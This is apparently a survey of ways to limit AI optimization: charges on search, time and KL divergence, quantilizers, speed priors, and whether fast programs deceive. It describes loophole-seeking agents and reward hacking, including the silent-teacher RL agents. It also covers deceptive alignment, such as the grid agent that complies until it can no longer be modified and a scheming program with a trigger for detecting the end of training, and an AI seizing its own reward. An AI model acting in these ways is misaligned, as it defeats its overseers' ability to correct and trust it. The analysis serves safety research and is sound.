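An agent holding a plan exactly at the threshold is indifferent between using it and drawing again. Since the draws are independent, drawing again is worth as much as starting the search from scratch, so the expected net value of the whole search must equal the threshold.

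The agent in this model maximizes its total utility, yet it behaves like a satisficer, taking the first plan that is good enough. If c, the penalty for each plan it examines, is above 0.5, it doesn't search at all and uses its default plan. The total penalty an agent incurs is a poor sign of its capability. When c falls to a quarter of its original value, the agent examines twice as many plans, finds better ones and incurs half the total penalty. It also gains 0.1 utility on every problem, which gives it a reason to invest in lowering c.

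Extreme plans can still pass, as with any satisficing threshold. When the threshold is 0.8, one in twenty of the plans the agent accepts is worth more than 0.99.

### When plans have no upper limit

Kinniment's worked example caps the value of a plan at 1, and Hay and colleagues also assume that utilities are bounded. Without a cap, an agent that stops when the expected gain from another draw falls to c can search far more, because that gain may shrink very slowly as its best plan improves.

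The table compares three distributions of plan values. In the exponential case, plans are worth 1 on average, and the chance that a plan is worth more than x is e⁻ˣ. In the heavy-tailed case, every plan is worth at least 1, and the chance that a plan is worth more than x is 1/x².

| Plan values | Price per draw | Threshold | Expected draws | Expected spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.10 |
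| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Exponential | 0.02 | 3.9 | 50 | 1 |
| Exponential | 0.005 | 5.3 | 200 | 1 |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.02 | 50 | 2,500 | 50 |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.005 | 200 | 40,000 | 200 |

If plan values have a heavy tail, the penalty per plan that stopped the first agent after five plans lets an agent examine 2,500. Cutting the penalty to a quarter now multiplies the number of plans examined by sixteen. If the tail is heavier still, so that the chance of exceeding x is 1/x, plan values have no finite average. The expected gain from drawing another plan is then always infinite, so no finite penalty stops the agent.

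A designer can avoid this by giving the agent a utility function with an upper limit. A limit far above the value of ordinary plans would help little, however, because the agent would search almost as if it had no limit until its plans came close to it. The designer therefore has to know roughly how good the available plans are before choosing either the limit or the penalty for each step of search.

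### A charge on time

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Linda Linsefors proposed a penalty on time instead of search steps. The agent chooses both a plan and a finishing time T, and maximizes

U(T) − λT,

where U(T) is a utility with upper and lower limits that depends only on the state of the world at time T. The clock starts when the agent begins optimizing. Linsefors left T to the agent because designers don't know in advance when further work will stop being useful.

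By the same reasoning that limits information to R/λ, an agent whose utility lies between Umin and Umax never plans to go on longer than

T = (Umax − Umin)/λ.

If utility runs from 0 to 1 and each hour costs 0.01, the ceiling is 100 hours.

A machine a thousand times as fast can do as much computation in the same 100 hours as the original machine would do in eleven years. Faster hardware also affects agents that stop well before the 100-hour limit. In Kinniment's model, a penalty on time makes the penalty per draw, c, equal to λ multiplied by the time the draw takes. A machine four times as fast would reduce c from 0.02 to 0.005, so the agent's threshold would rise from 0.8 to 0.9 and its total time would fall by half.

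Linsefors preferred penalizing physical time to penalizing processor steps because time passes whether the agent thinks, acts or delegates. But a time penalty also encourages the agent to rush. If success is worth 1 and each hour subtracts 0.01, a one-hour plan that succeeds 95% of the time is worth 0.94, while a ten-hour plan that always succeeds is worth 0.90. The agent will choose the faster plan even if the slower one uses the nine extra hours for safety checks.

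The formula doesn't specify what the agent does after T. Linsefors worried that an agent unsure whether T had passed would keep maximizing in case it had not, even as that became less likely. One remedy was to reward the AI for the probability that it is off at time T, but Linsefors could define "off" only by what a human would judge on seeing the state of the world. Kinniment suggests that a penalty on computation might sometimes lead to shutdown without an extra reward. For example, once an agent has checked its answers to a set of puzzles well enough, further computation would lower its score, so its best option might be to turn itself off.

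### Whether the charge reaches the search

A commenter objected to Linsefors that the agent still looks for the best possible combination of plan and finishing time, which is hardly mild. If a planner could compare every plan before the time penalty began, it would pick the one with the highest U(T) − λT. The penalty would rule out slow plans, but the chosen plan could be as bizarre as anything a planner without the penalty would choose.

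The reply is that an embedded agent, one whose thinking is a physical part of the world it acts on, can't search before the penalty starts to apply. Comparing plans takes time or computation, and the penalty covers both that search and the search for the best T. Kinniment uses the same fact to argue that an agent can maximize its overall utility while searching only mildly for plans.

Kinniment extends the argument to flaws in the charge. Suppose one plan in a thousand evades the charge, perhaps by delegating the thinking, and is so attractive that the agent would adopt it on sight. In the model with uniform values, an agent charged 0.02 per draw adopts such a plan on about 0.5% of problems, and an agent charged 0.005 does so on about 1%. An agent with no charge would almost certainly find one. Even a flawed charge therefore makes the agent less likely to find a way around it. But a 0.5%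 chance per problem grows to 39% over 100 problems and 99% over 1,000. The calculation also assumes that the agent draws plans blindly, and an agent that could guess where the loopholes were would find them sooner.

The reply also requires the agent to control how long it searches, which the commenter doubted. If a system performs the same amount of computation before every action, it cannot shorten its search in response to a penalty. Kinniment points to neural networks that avoid this problem, such as those that use Alex Graves's adaptive computation time. In this method, the network's output determines whether it continues computing, and training penalizes the time it takes. Kinniment leaves open how to account for the computation used in training.

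### Separating thinking from doing

Kinniment's model penalizes only the search for a plan. Kinniment expects that in practice designers would have to penalize all the computation an agent uses, including what it needs to carry out the plan. The penalty would then favor plans that are simple to execute as well as shorter searches. Raising it to make the search milder would also change which plans the agent prefers, and designers couldn't adjust the two effects separately.

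Penalizing execution can even make an agent search more. Suppose every plan succeeds and is worth 1, but the penalty for the computation needed to execute it would be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. An agent penalized only for deliberation, at 0.02 per plan it draws, takes the first plan because no other could be better. If the agent is also penalized for execution, the plans' net values are uniform from 0 to 1, and it draws five plans on average to find one that needs little computation to execute.

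Exempting execution from the penalty creates a loophole. An agent could choose the plan "run this program and do whatever it recommends" after almost no deliberation, and the program could then do the search during execution, without penalty. To close the loophole, designers would need a rule for which computations count as thinking.

That line is hard to draw for agents that work with software. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which applies Russell and Wefald's approach to agents that operate graphical interfaces, notes that an agent may have to act on its environment to observe it. A single tool may also both return information and carry out actions. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) avoids drawing the line by including the costs of thinking and acting in one problem. At every step, the agent either improves its current policy or takes the action the policy recommends,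 aiming to reach a goal at the lowest total expected cost. It will therefore think for an hour if that saves two hours of equally costly action. Kinniment suggests building systems in which execution uses little computation, or about the same amount for every plan, so that a general charge on computation falls mainly on search.

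## Theory of agents that pay for departing from a default policy

A designer who fixes a default policy in advance can penalize an agent even for its habits, which rational inattention does not penalize. A plan that is unlikely under that policy then incurs a penalty even if the agent carries it out every time.

The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence. If the default takes action a with probability D(a) and the agent takes it with probability P(a), the divergence is

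Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / D(a)].

The divergence is zero if the agent behaves exactly like the default. If the agent always takes an action that the default takes one time in a million, the divergence is ln 1,000,000, which is 13.8 nats or about 20 bits.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, study an agent that maximizes its expected utility minus λ times this divergence. The solution is

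P(a) = D(a) e^(U(a)/λ) / Σ D(b) e^(U(b)/λ).

This is Matějka and McKay's formula with the designer's default in place of the frequencies the agent chose for itself. When λ is very large, the agent follows the default, so no penalty can make it less capable than the default. As λ approaches zero, the agent settles on the best action that the default has any chance of taking.

Ortega and Braun derive the penalty for changing one's state of knowledge from three assumptions. It depends only on the probability of the new state given the old one, it is larger for less probable changes, and the penalties for successive changes add up. Only a multiple of −ln(probability) satisfies all three. They also give a physical example in which a piston pushes a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box. At constant temperature, this takes work proportional to −ln p. A train's position can record a bit just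 as a molecule's can, but moving a train takes far more work, so in physical terms λ depends on the machinery.

They connect the divergence to thinking by describing an agent that, like Kinniment's, draws options at random and keeps the best one. The more options it draws, the further its choices move from the distribution it draws from, and 1/λ plays roughly the role of the number of draws. Their theorem about this match is informative only for large numbers of draws, when both kinds of agent almost always choose the best option. They also require that the agent not reason about its own constraints, which avoids the regress of deciding how to decide.

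The divergence grows much more slowly than the number of options the agent searches. If no two options are equally good, an agent that takes the best of n draws from the default policy diverges from that policy by ln n − 1 + 1/n nats, which is 0.8 nats for 5 draws and 6.8 nats for 2,500. Taking 500 times as many draws therefore raises the penalty only about eightfold.

### The charge in language-model training

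Developers already use this charge when they train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They start with a base model trained to predict text and fit a reward model to people's judgments of answers. Then they train the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from the base model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the objective as expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. This is Ortega and Braun's objective, with the base model as the default and β as the price λ. (Ortega and Braun use the letter β for 1/λ, which invites confusion.)

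Developers add the penalty because the reward model contains errors, not to keep the model weak. They hope that these errors are small as long as the answers resemble the base model's. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which performance by the true standard began to fall once a model had drifted too far from the base model. Some developers adjust the size of the penalty during training to hold the divergence near a target, which in effect allows the model a fixed amount of divergence.

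### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a stricter way to tie an agent to a default. A quantilizer ranks the default's possible actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to the default's probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the default might be a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to perform them. The quantilizer would then behave like a compromise between that person and a maximizer.

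Suppose q is 1%. The agent discards the bottom 99% of the default's probability, so each action it keeps becomes 100 times as likely. The expected harm from anything the designers left out of the utility function is therefore at most 100 times what it would be under the default. If the default would crash the stock market once in a million decisions, the quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000.

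Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. Carey (2019) gives the intuition in *When to use quantilization*. If an agent makes some action much more likely than the default does, that action might be the one with the hidden cost. An agent that adds a penalty for actions unlikely under the default to its utility, and picks the highest-scoring action, has no such guarantee.

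A penalty on search can produce a similar guarantee. If an agent draws its plans blindly from the default and examines n of them on average, it cannot make any plan more than n times as likely as it is under the default. Kinniment's agent adopted a rare loophole about as often as this limit allows.

A KL budget gives much weaker protection against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. A 1% quantilizer has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the default policy. An agent with a KL budget of 4.6 nats could take an action about 25% of the time even if the default policy takes it only once in a billion decisions. The quantilizer would take the same action at most once in 10 million decisions. The KL budget limits an average, so an agent can use all of it on one unlikely action.

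Quantilizers have problems besides the question of whether they would stay quantilizers if they could rewrite themselves. MIRI notes that they behave poorly in repeated games. After three decisions at q = 1%, a particular combination of actions may be a million times as likely as under the default. Quantilizing over whole plans keeps the factor at 100, but requires the agent to rank whole plans. A quantilizer's safety also depends on the default being fairly safe. If ordinary human actions often have enormous good and bad effects that roughly cancel out, a quantilizer may multiply the bad effects without preserving the good ones.

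Carey finds that quantilizing is the right choice only if the effects that the designers left out could be very bad but never very good. If the hidden losses are limited, the agent might do better by maximizing. If hidden losses and hidden gains are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the default gives any guarantee. Carey thinks that a fully general, autonomous task probably falls into the last case.

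### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

Here too, an action can become at most e^(R/λ) times as likely as it is under the default policy, but only if utility has a limited range R. Rewards in language-model training often have no such limit, and Kwa and colleagues show what can go wrong in that case.

One analysis treats the measured reward as the sum of true utility and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the default policy, then for any reward target, however high, and any KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target while staying within that divergence from the default.

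To see why, take the heavy-tailed plans of the previous section, where the chance that a plan is worth more than x is 1/x² and the average value is 2. The default finds a plan worth more than a million once in 10¹² tries. Suppose the agent chooses such plans once in 10,000 tries and otherwise copies the default. These plans are worth 2 million on average, so they add about 200 to the agent's average reward, while the agent's divergence from the default is less than 0.002 nats. The agent could gain the same 200 with a divergence of only about 0.0000025 nats by choosing plans worth more than a billion once in 10 million tries.

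Kwa and colleagues prove that when true utility is light-tailed but errors make the measured reward heavy-tailed, the measured reward can rise without limit while true utility ends up no better than the default policy's. If utility and error are instead both light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, true utility grows without limit as the penalty for departing from the default shrinks.

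They then tested two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. The rewards were mostly consistent with light tails. The best input their search found for Starling was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of divergence from the default policy, while raising the average reward by about 0.02.

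The search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out heavier tails. A light tail wouldn't guarantee a good outcome either, because the errors in real reward models are probably not independent of true utility. The theorem shows only that bad low-divergence policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think that training that penalizes divergence at a fixed rate is more likely to increase both reward and divergence than to find such a policy. Capping the reward would avoid the problem but could distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to care about very large gains or losses.

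Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose changing the charge instead of the reward. They use the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order α:

1/(α − 1) × ln Σ D(a) [P(a)/D(a)]^α.

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders give more weight to actions whose probability has grown by a large factor. At infinite order only the largest factor counts, and a quantilizer caps that factor. In the example above, where the agent raised a 10⁻¹² chance to one in 10,000, the divergence would be about 9.2 nats at order 2, compared with 0.002 for the KL divergence.

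Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the expected reward finite for many heavy-tailed distributions. The proof covers tails that fall like exp(−x^θ) for any positive θ, but not power laws such as 1/x², so it would not apply to the example. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token sequences chosen to attack the reward model, higher-order Rényi divergences reduced extreme rewards and kept the measured reward closer to the true one than the KL divergence did.

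### When the default is an imitation

All these guarantees are relative to the default, and a language model's default is a model trained to predict what people write, not a person the designers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent that stays close to an imitation of people may not stay close to the people themselves.

Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a 1% chance. The imitator is excellent by the usual standard, since the divergence of the people from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

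An imitator that reasons carefully has to leave such possibilities open, because it can't be sure how people would act in situations it has never observed. Cohen and colleagues make this precise with an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction. The imitator considers every computer program that could be generating people's actions. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start with more weight. The imitator then shifts weight towards the programs that best predicted the observed actions. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

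The agent has a utility function with values between 0 and 1 and a KL budget for its whole lifetime. Now take any event that has never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that once it happens, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible utility while departing from the imitator by no more than about

K(goal) + K(event) + K(target) + d bits.

Here K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, and d is a small constant for the code that searches plans. The search uses the target, a number, to decide when a policy is good enough. The bound doesn't depend on how people behave, how long the agent acts or how much human data the imitator has learned from.

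For every program the imitator considers, the proof builds a second version that behaves exactly like the original until the event happens, then pursues the agent's goal almost optimally. This change adds Δ bits to the program, where Δ is the sum above, so each altered program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of its original. The two make identical predictions until the event, so earlier data can't change that ratio. When the event happens, programs that pursue the goal almost optimally therefore have at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight. The imitator then gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it, so the divergence is at most Δ bits.

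The agent can also save its budget. It copies the imitator without charge until something suitably new happens, and then switches.

More training data helps very little. As data accumulates, more of the simple events have already happened, and the agent has to wait for one that takes longer to describe. But the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit, including the logarithm of the logarithm of time. One reason is that reaching a new time step is itself an event, and a very late step, such as step 10¹⁰⁰, can take only a few symbols to describe.

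A per-bit penalty has the same weakness as a budget. If switching would raise the agent's utility by g and takes Δ bits to describe, the designers would need a penalty of at least g/Δ per bit to deter it. For a gain of 0.5 and a description of 500 bits, that is 0.001 per bit. The designers would have to know both numbers, and the same per-bit penalty would apply to every useful departure from the default.

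The result depends on strong assumptions, including the use of Solomonoff induction, which is not computable. The danger also depends on near-maximal reward being a bad outcome, for instance because the agent could secure it only by taking control of its own reward. The agent must be clever enough to find such a strategy and able to wait. A sufficiently tight lifetime budget would still block the switch.

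### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of the effect in a real language model. An agent played a teacher in a chat, and the Mixtral base model played the student. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward after each reply. Each chat ended after 256 tokens. The default policy was the same Mixtral base model writing the teacher's lines.

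They first tried a fixed penalty per token, as developers usually do, but had difficulty setting its size. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty hardly mattered, and when the penalty was large enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They therefore built the agent so that it could not exceed a budget for the whole chat. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

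The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student often was too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish the pattern. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so the agent could continue while using almost no more of its budget. It also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the chat. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all its budget trying to get empty replies but couldn't guarantee them.

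A budget of 10 nats would roughly allow the agent to do consistently what one teacher in 22,000 does, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly stay silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from the model.

They then doubled the length of the chats without changing the total divergence budget, which halved the average per token. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A developer who watched only the divergence per token would have concluded that the longer chats were closer to the default.

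GPT-3.5 Turbo also compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of pairs and to the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. It judged the base model more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agent in 96% of pairs.

This supports the claim that an agent can, for only a small penalty, redirect an imitator into simple behavior that people rarely show. It doesn't test whether near-optimal strategies are simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. The agents became worse teachers than the default policy, which is an unintended kind of low capability, and they did not become dangerously capable.

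### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the default. It keeps a set of the most plausible models of the people it imitates, and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. If three models give an action probabilities of 5%, 2% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. When the models' predictions differ, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

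If the true model of the people is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people would. An agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the people, and will never do something they would never do. The designers can make the true model as likely as they want to stay in the set by admitting less plausible models, but a larger set leads to more disagreement and more requests for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda showed earlier that such requests become rare over time, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum.

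Nobody knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a first step, but they hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe could happen, since all the models might overlook the same possibility. They describe the method's likely performance as "decently-superhuman", so they don't expect it to keep an agent weak.

### What a charge on departures can cap

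The theorem about imitators would still apply under a stricter measure than KL divergence. The proof makes each course of action at most 2^Δ times likelier, so the same number of bits is enough under a Rényi penalty of any order, or for a quantilizer with q = 2^(−Δ). The total number of bits allowed is what matters. A 1% quantilizer that chooses once among plans for its whole lifetime has 6.6 bits, surely too few to describe an event and a goal, while one that quantilizes 100 decisions separately has 664 bits, which might be plenty.

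A penalty of this kind limits how many arbitrary choices an agent can make that the default would not have predicted. If an agent exactly follows a million random instructions, each a choice between two equally likely options, the penalty is a million bits. If a short program generates the million actions, the penalty is roughly the length of the program, however much computation it takes to run. "Search for the plan with the highest reward" is a short program. The penalty therefore restrains an agent that needs a long, patternless plan much more than one that works out its plan from a simple goal.

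Real base models are not ideal imitators, and they can't predict the output of a search they couldn't carry out themselves. Agents penalized for departing from today's base models therefore probably incur a large penalty for using sophisticated strategies. This protection could weaken as base models improve, since a better predictor may need fewer hints before it continues a clever strategy on its own.

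A better default also raises the agent's capability directly. Suppose the reward is 5 for success and 0 for failure, and the penalty is 1 per nat of departure from the default. If the default succeeds once in 1,000 tries, the agent succeeds 13% of the time and departs from the default by 0.51 nats. If developers then train a new default that succeeds half the time, the agent succeeds 99.3% of the time and departs from the new default by 0.65 nats.

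## Theory of selecting programs that compute little

In the models so far, an agent, while working, weighs a penalty on its own thinking. A designer or a training process can instead compare many finished programs and choose one partly for how little it computes. The chosen program need not represent the penalty at all.

Ideally, such a choice yields the best program for a given machine and environment, which Russell and Subramanian call bounded-optimal. One of their examples is tournament chess against grandmasters on a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory. The memory holds about 67 million bits, so it could contain any of about 2^67,000,000 programs. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one has the highest expected score.

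That program could be a very strong player. The small machine limits what the program can store and compute during a game, but the search for the program happens elsewhere and may use any amount of computation.

Adding a penalty on running time doesn't change this. Suppose the designer has a list of decision procedures, each with a quality q and a running time t, and the penalty is c per second. Russell and Subramanian show that the best program is then the single procedure with the highest q − ct. For example, if three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and run for 2, 5 and 7 seconds, the slowest is best whenever c is below 0.1, and all three are worse than doing nothing whenever c is above 0.1.

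Suppose further training produces a procedure with a quality of 0.9 that takes 2 seconds. With a penalty of 0.05 per second, its net value is 0.80, compared with 0.35 for the procedure chosen before. The designer switches, so running time falls from 7 seconds to 2 while quality rises from 0.7 to 0.9. Choosing programs under a time penalty therefore favors discoveries that give higher quality for the same running time. Russell and Subramanian point out that the learning algorithm in their analysis was outside the agent, so its running time didn't count against the agent.

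### The speed prior

To compare programs, a designer must decide how to weigh running time against other qualities, such as length. The idealized imitator in the previous section gives an n-bit program a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, regardless of running time. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an alternative, the speed prior, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). He imagined a "Great Programmer" who computes every possible universe with limited resources. On this assumption, the prior probability of anything should be inversely proportional to the resources that the best method needs to compute it.

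*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that Schmidhuber's prior gives an n-bit program that runs for t steps a weight of 2⁻²ⁿ/t, up to a constant factor. It also proposes a simpler prior with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ/t. Adding one bit to a program's length lowers its weight as much as doubling its running time under the simpler prior, and as much as quadrupling its running time under Schmidhuber's.

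If only length matters, a 90-bit program that takes a million steps has 1,024 times the weight of a 100-bit program that takes a thousand. The simpler speed prior gives the two almost equal weight. Schmidhuber's gives the shorter, slower program about 1,000 times the weight of the other. Both speed priors still largely favor short programs, because they count only the logarithm of the running time.

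They also leave a predictor very capable. Filan and colleagues prove that a predictor using the simpler version does almost as well as one that ignores running time, provided an efficient program could estimate the probabilities behind the data. (A program is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data.) If the data follow an efficiently computable rule with no randomness, the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of their length.

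Filan and colleagues prove that no efficient program can calculate the predictions in general, and their own method takes doubly exponential time. The time penalty applies to the programs the predictor considers, not to the predictor itself.

### When training produces a program that searches

A trained program may follow rules of thumb tuned in training, or it may search for good actions when it runs. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) analyzes which kind of program a training process is likely to produce. It warns that a program that searches may look for actions that serve a goal its designers didn't intend.

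Their simple model measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose an environment contains N situations and each needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend. It uses f(x) of them to build a program that can do x bits of search at run time, and divides the rest evenly among the situations. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

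bits, and training picks the x that makes this as large as possible.

In this model, a fixed penalty holds search down only while the range of tasks stays the same. Suppose f(x) is x² and P is large. The best x is then N/2, so training on 20 situations produces a program that does 10 bits of search. If the designers subtract 0.5 for each bit of run-time search, the best x falls to 5. But if they later train on 40 situations with the same penalty, it returns to 10.

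Hubinger and colleagues expect penalties on running time to discourage search and penalties on program length to encourage it. Their example is a program that has to output a path through one long maze. Listing every turn takes many bits, whereas a general method for solving mazes may take few. Training that prefers short programs might therefore produce a solver for all mazes, even though the training only ever used one. A penalty on running time instead favours working out the route during training and storing it. They also offer a "speculative conjecture" that the smallest circuit that solves a problem never contains a search of this kind.

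The result depends on how heavily the designers penalize time. Suppose the maze has 1,000 forks with two branches each, so the stored route takes 1,000 bits and about 1,000 steps, while the general solver takes 300 bits and a million steps. Under the simpler speed prior, the solver's extra time adds only 10 bits to its penalty, so its total is 690 bits lower. For training to select the stored route, the designers would have to penalize each step directly, by more than about 0.0007 bits.

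Hubinger and colleagues call a time penalty "a double-edged sword", because if training does produce a program that searches, the penalty may give it a worse goal. They compare this with evolution. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain needs much less thought to avoid it. A time penalty favors programs that pursue simple stand-ins for what the designers want, and these may fail in new situations. For example, a cleaning robot that aims to collect dust will clean floors in training, but it might later vacuum the soil out of a potted plant.

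### Tables instead of methods

In reply to Kulveit's proposal, a commenter argued that penalizing computation pushes a system towards a lookup table and so makes it less general. The stored maze route is a small example of this. But a less general system isn't necessarily weak at what it does. Hubinger and colleagues note that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. A program that follows such rules would play tic-tac-toe just as well under a penalty on computation, though it would be useless on a larger board.

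The same holds for harder tasks. Finding the right entry in a table with a well-arranged binary tree takes, on average, at most one yes-or-no question more than the entropy of the inputs in bits. For inputs with 20 bits of entropy, that is about 21 questions, however good the stored answers are. If a powerful planner filled in the table, the program gives that planner's answers. The penalty makes the system safer mainly by leaving it unable to cope with inputs that nobody foresaw. That limitation would suit a designer who wants one task done, as long as the task itself isn't dangerous.

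A lookup table can replace computation only if it is small enough to store. Suppose a program sees 100 strings of 20 bits, each labeled yes or no according to a hidden rule, and has to label one more string. Its input is 2,120 bits long, so a complete table would need 2²¹²⁰ entries. A binary tree would reach the right entry in 2,120 steps, which might well be faster than working out the rule. In that case, a designer who penalized only the steps taken would prefer the table. Penalizing every component of the machine would rule the table out, and no physical machine could hold it anyway, so the program has to contain a method for learning rules from examples.

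### Whether fast programs are less likely to deceive

Some researchers hope that a time penalty would prevent a model from behaving well in training only so that training won't change it. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and illustrate it with an agent on a grid of nine squares. The designers want the agent to reach corner A, but it wants to reach corner B. It will run five times, and the designers can modify it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, the designers change its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times.

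This deception takes extra computation because the agent has to work out what the designers want and watch for the right moment to switch. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a time penalty to count against it. They add that on complex tasks the extra computation could be small compared with the computation the task needs.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), an online essay, develops the case for the penalty by comparing three programs:

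- An honest program stores a good approximation of the designers' goal and pursues it.
- A switching program stores the same goal, a different goal of its own, and a test for whether training is over. The test might be whether anyone has published the factors of a certain 617-digit number, which designers who don't know the factors can't fake.
- A scheming program stores only a very simple goal of its own. On every run it works out that it should discover what the designers want and do that for now.

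The switching program is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one, so penalties on length and time both count against it. The scheming program is slower than the honest one but may be shorter, so whether the penalties favor it depends on how heavily they weight time relative to length.

On the nine-square grid, the prior strongly favors the honest program. Naming corner A takes no more bits than naming corner B, so scheming saves no bits and adds steps. But suppose the designers' real goal takes 200 more bits to store than the schemer's. The simpler speed prior then favors the scheming program unless it takes more than 2²⁰⁰ times as long to run as the honest one.

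The essay's author doubts that working a fact out again is ever penalized less than storing it, because a search must go through many wrong answers. If the scheming program had to guess the 200 bits blindly, and each guess took as long to test as the rest of its work, it would take about 2²⁰⁰ times as long and lose its advantage. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that a deceptive model can learn about the designers' goal from its surroundings. Reading a page of instructions might take only a few thousand steps.

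A direct penalty on each step could still work. If scheming adds 10,000 steps to each run, the penalty has to exceed 0.02 bits per step to outweigh the 200 bits the scheming program saves by being shorter. The essay proposes a practical version in which developers start training with very little computing time per action and raise the limit gradually until the model performs well. If the honest program needs a million steps, the increases have to be smaller than 1%, or the scheming program may fit under the same limit and win because it is shorter. A fixed limit also leaves spare time for scheming on all but the hardest inputs.

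The essay describes other weaknesses of the approach. If a model can carry memories from one run to the next, it has to work out its scheme only once, and the penalty loses most of its effect. A model might also acquire a bad goal early in training, before it understands its situation, and a preference for fast programs might not remove that goal later. Too strong a preference for speed may also make models worse at their tasks. Choosing the smallest network that fits the training data perfectly would select a size that tends to do worse on new data than either smaller or much larger networks.

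Evan Hubinger has argued that even the fastest program for a task may be deceptive. In the labeling task above, no machine can store all the answers, so the fastest practical program has to learn a rule from the examples and then apply it. A time penalty limits the total time for learning and applying the rule, but it doesn't require the rule itself to be the fastest available. If finding a faster rule would take a million extra steps, and running the slower rule takes only 10,000 extra, the fastest program overall uses the slower rule. If the quickest way to learn is to look for simple rules, the program may select rules for simplicity, which would again give scheming programs an advantage.

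Hubinger also gives a formal version. He supposes that, for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that reaches a certain average score works by learning, and that on one of these tasks it learns something deceptive. He then combines the tasks into a single task that begins by drawing one of them at random. The same circuit is the smallest that reaches that score on the combined task, so it is deceptive there too.

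The proof assumes that learning produces a deceptive model on at least one task, and it would work equally well for any other flaw. It therefore shows that penalizing the outer program's size doesn't remove flaws in what the program learns, but it doesn't show that such flaws arise. In the labeling task, the program learns a rule about strings of bits, which has no goals and makes no plans. The danger arises only in tasks where the learned model itself makes plans about the world. A fast program could also store good rules of thumb for most problems and do little learning, though this becomes harder as the range of tasks grows.

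### Penalizing memory to remove ambition

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) use a related penalty for a different purpose in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. They want an agent that is at least as intelligent as a human but has no interest in gaining power over the outside world. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It tries to maximize only the current episode's reward, and the episode ends before the door opens, so nothing it causes outside can affect that reward.

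BoMAI could still go wrong if it mistakenly believed that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding, rather than the number the operator entered. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that later alters the memory. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both beliefs fit BoMAI's experience equally well, so evidence can't rule out the dangerous one.

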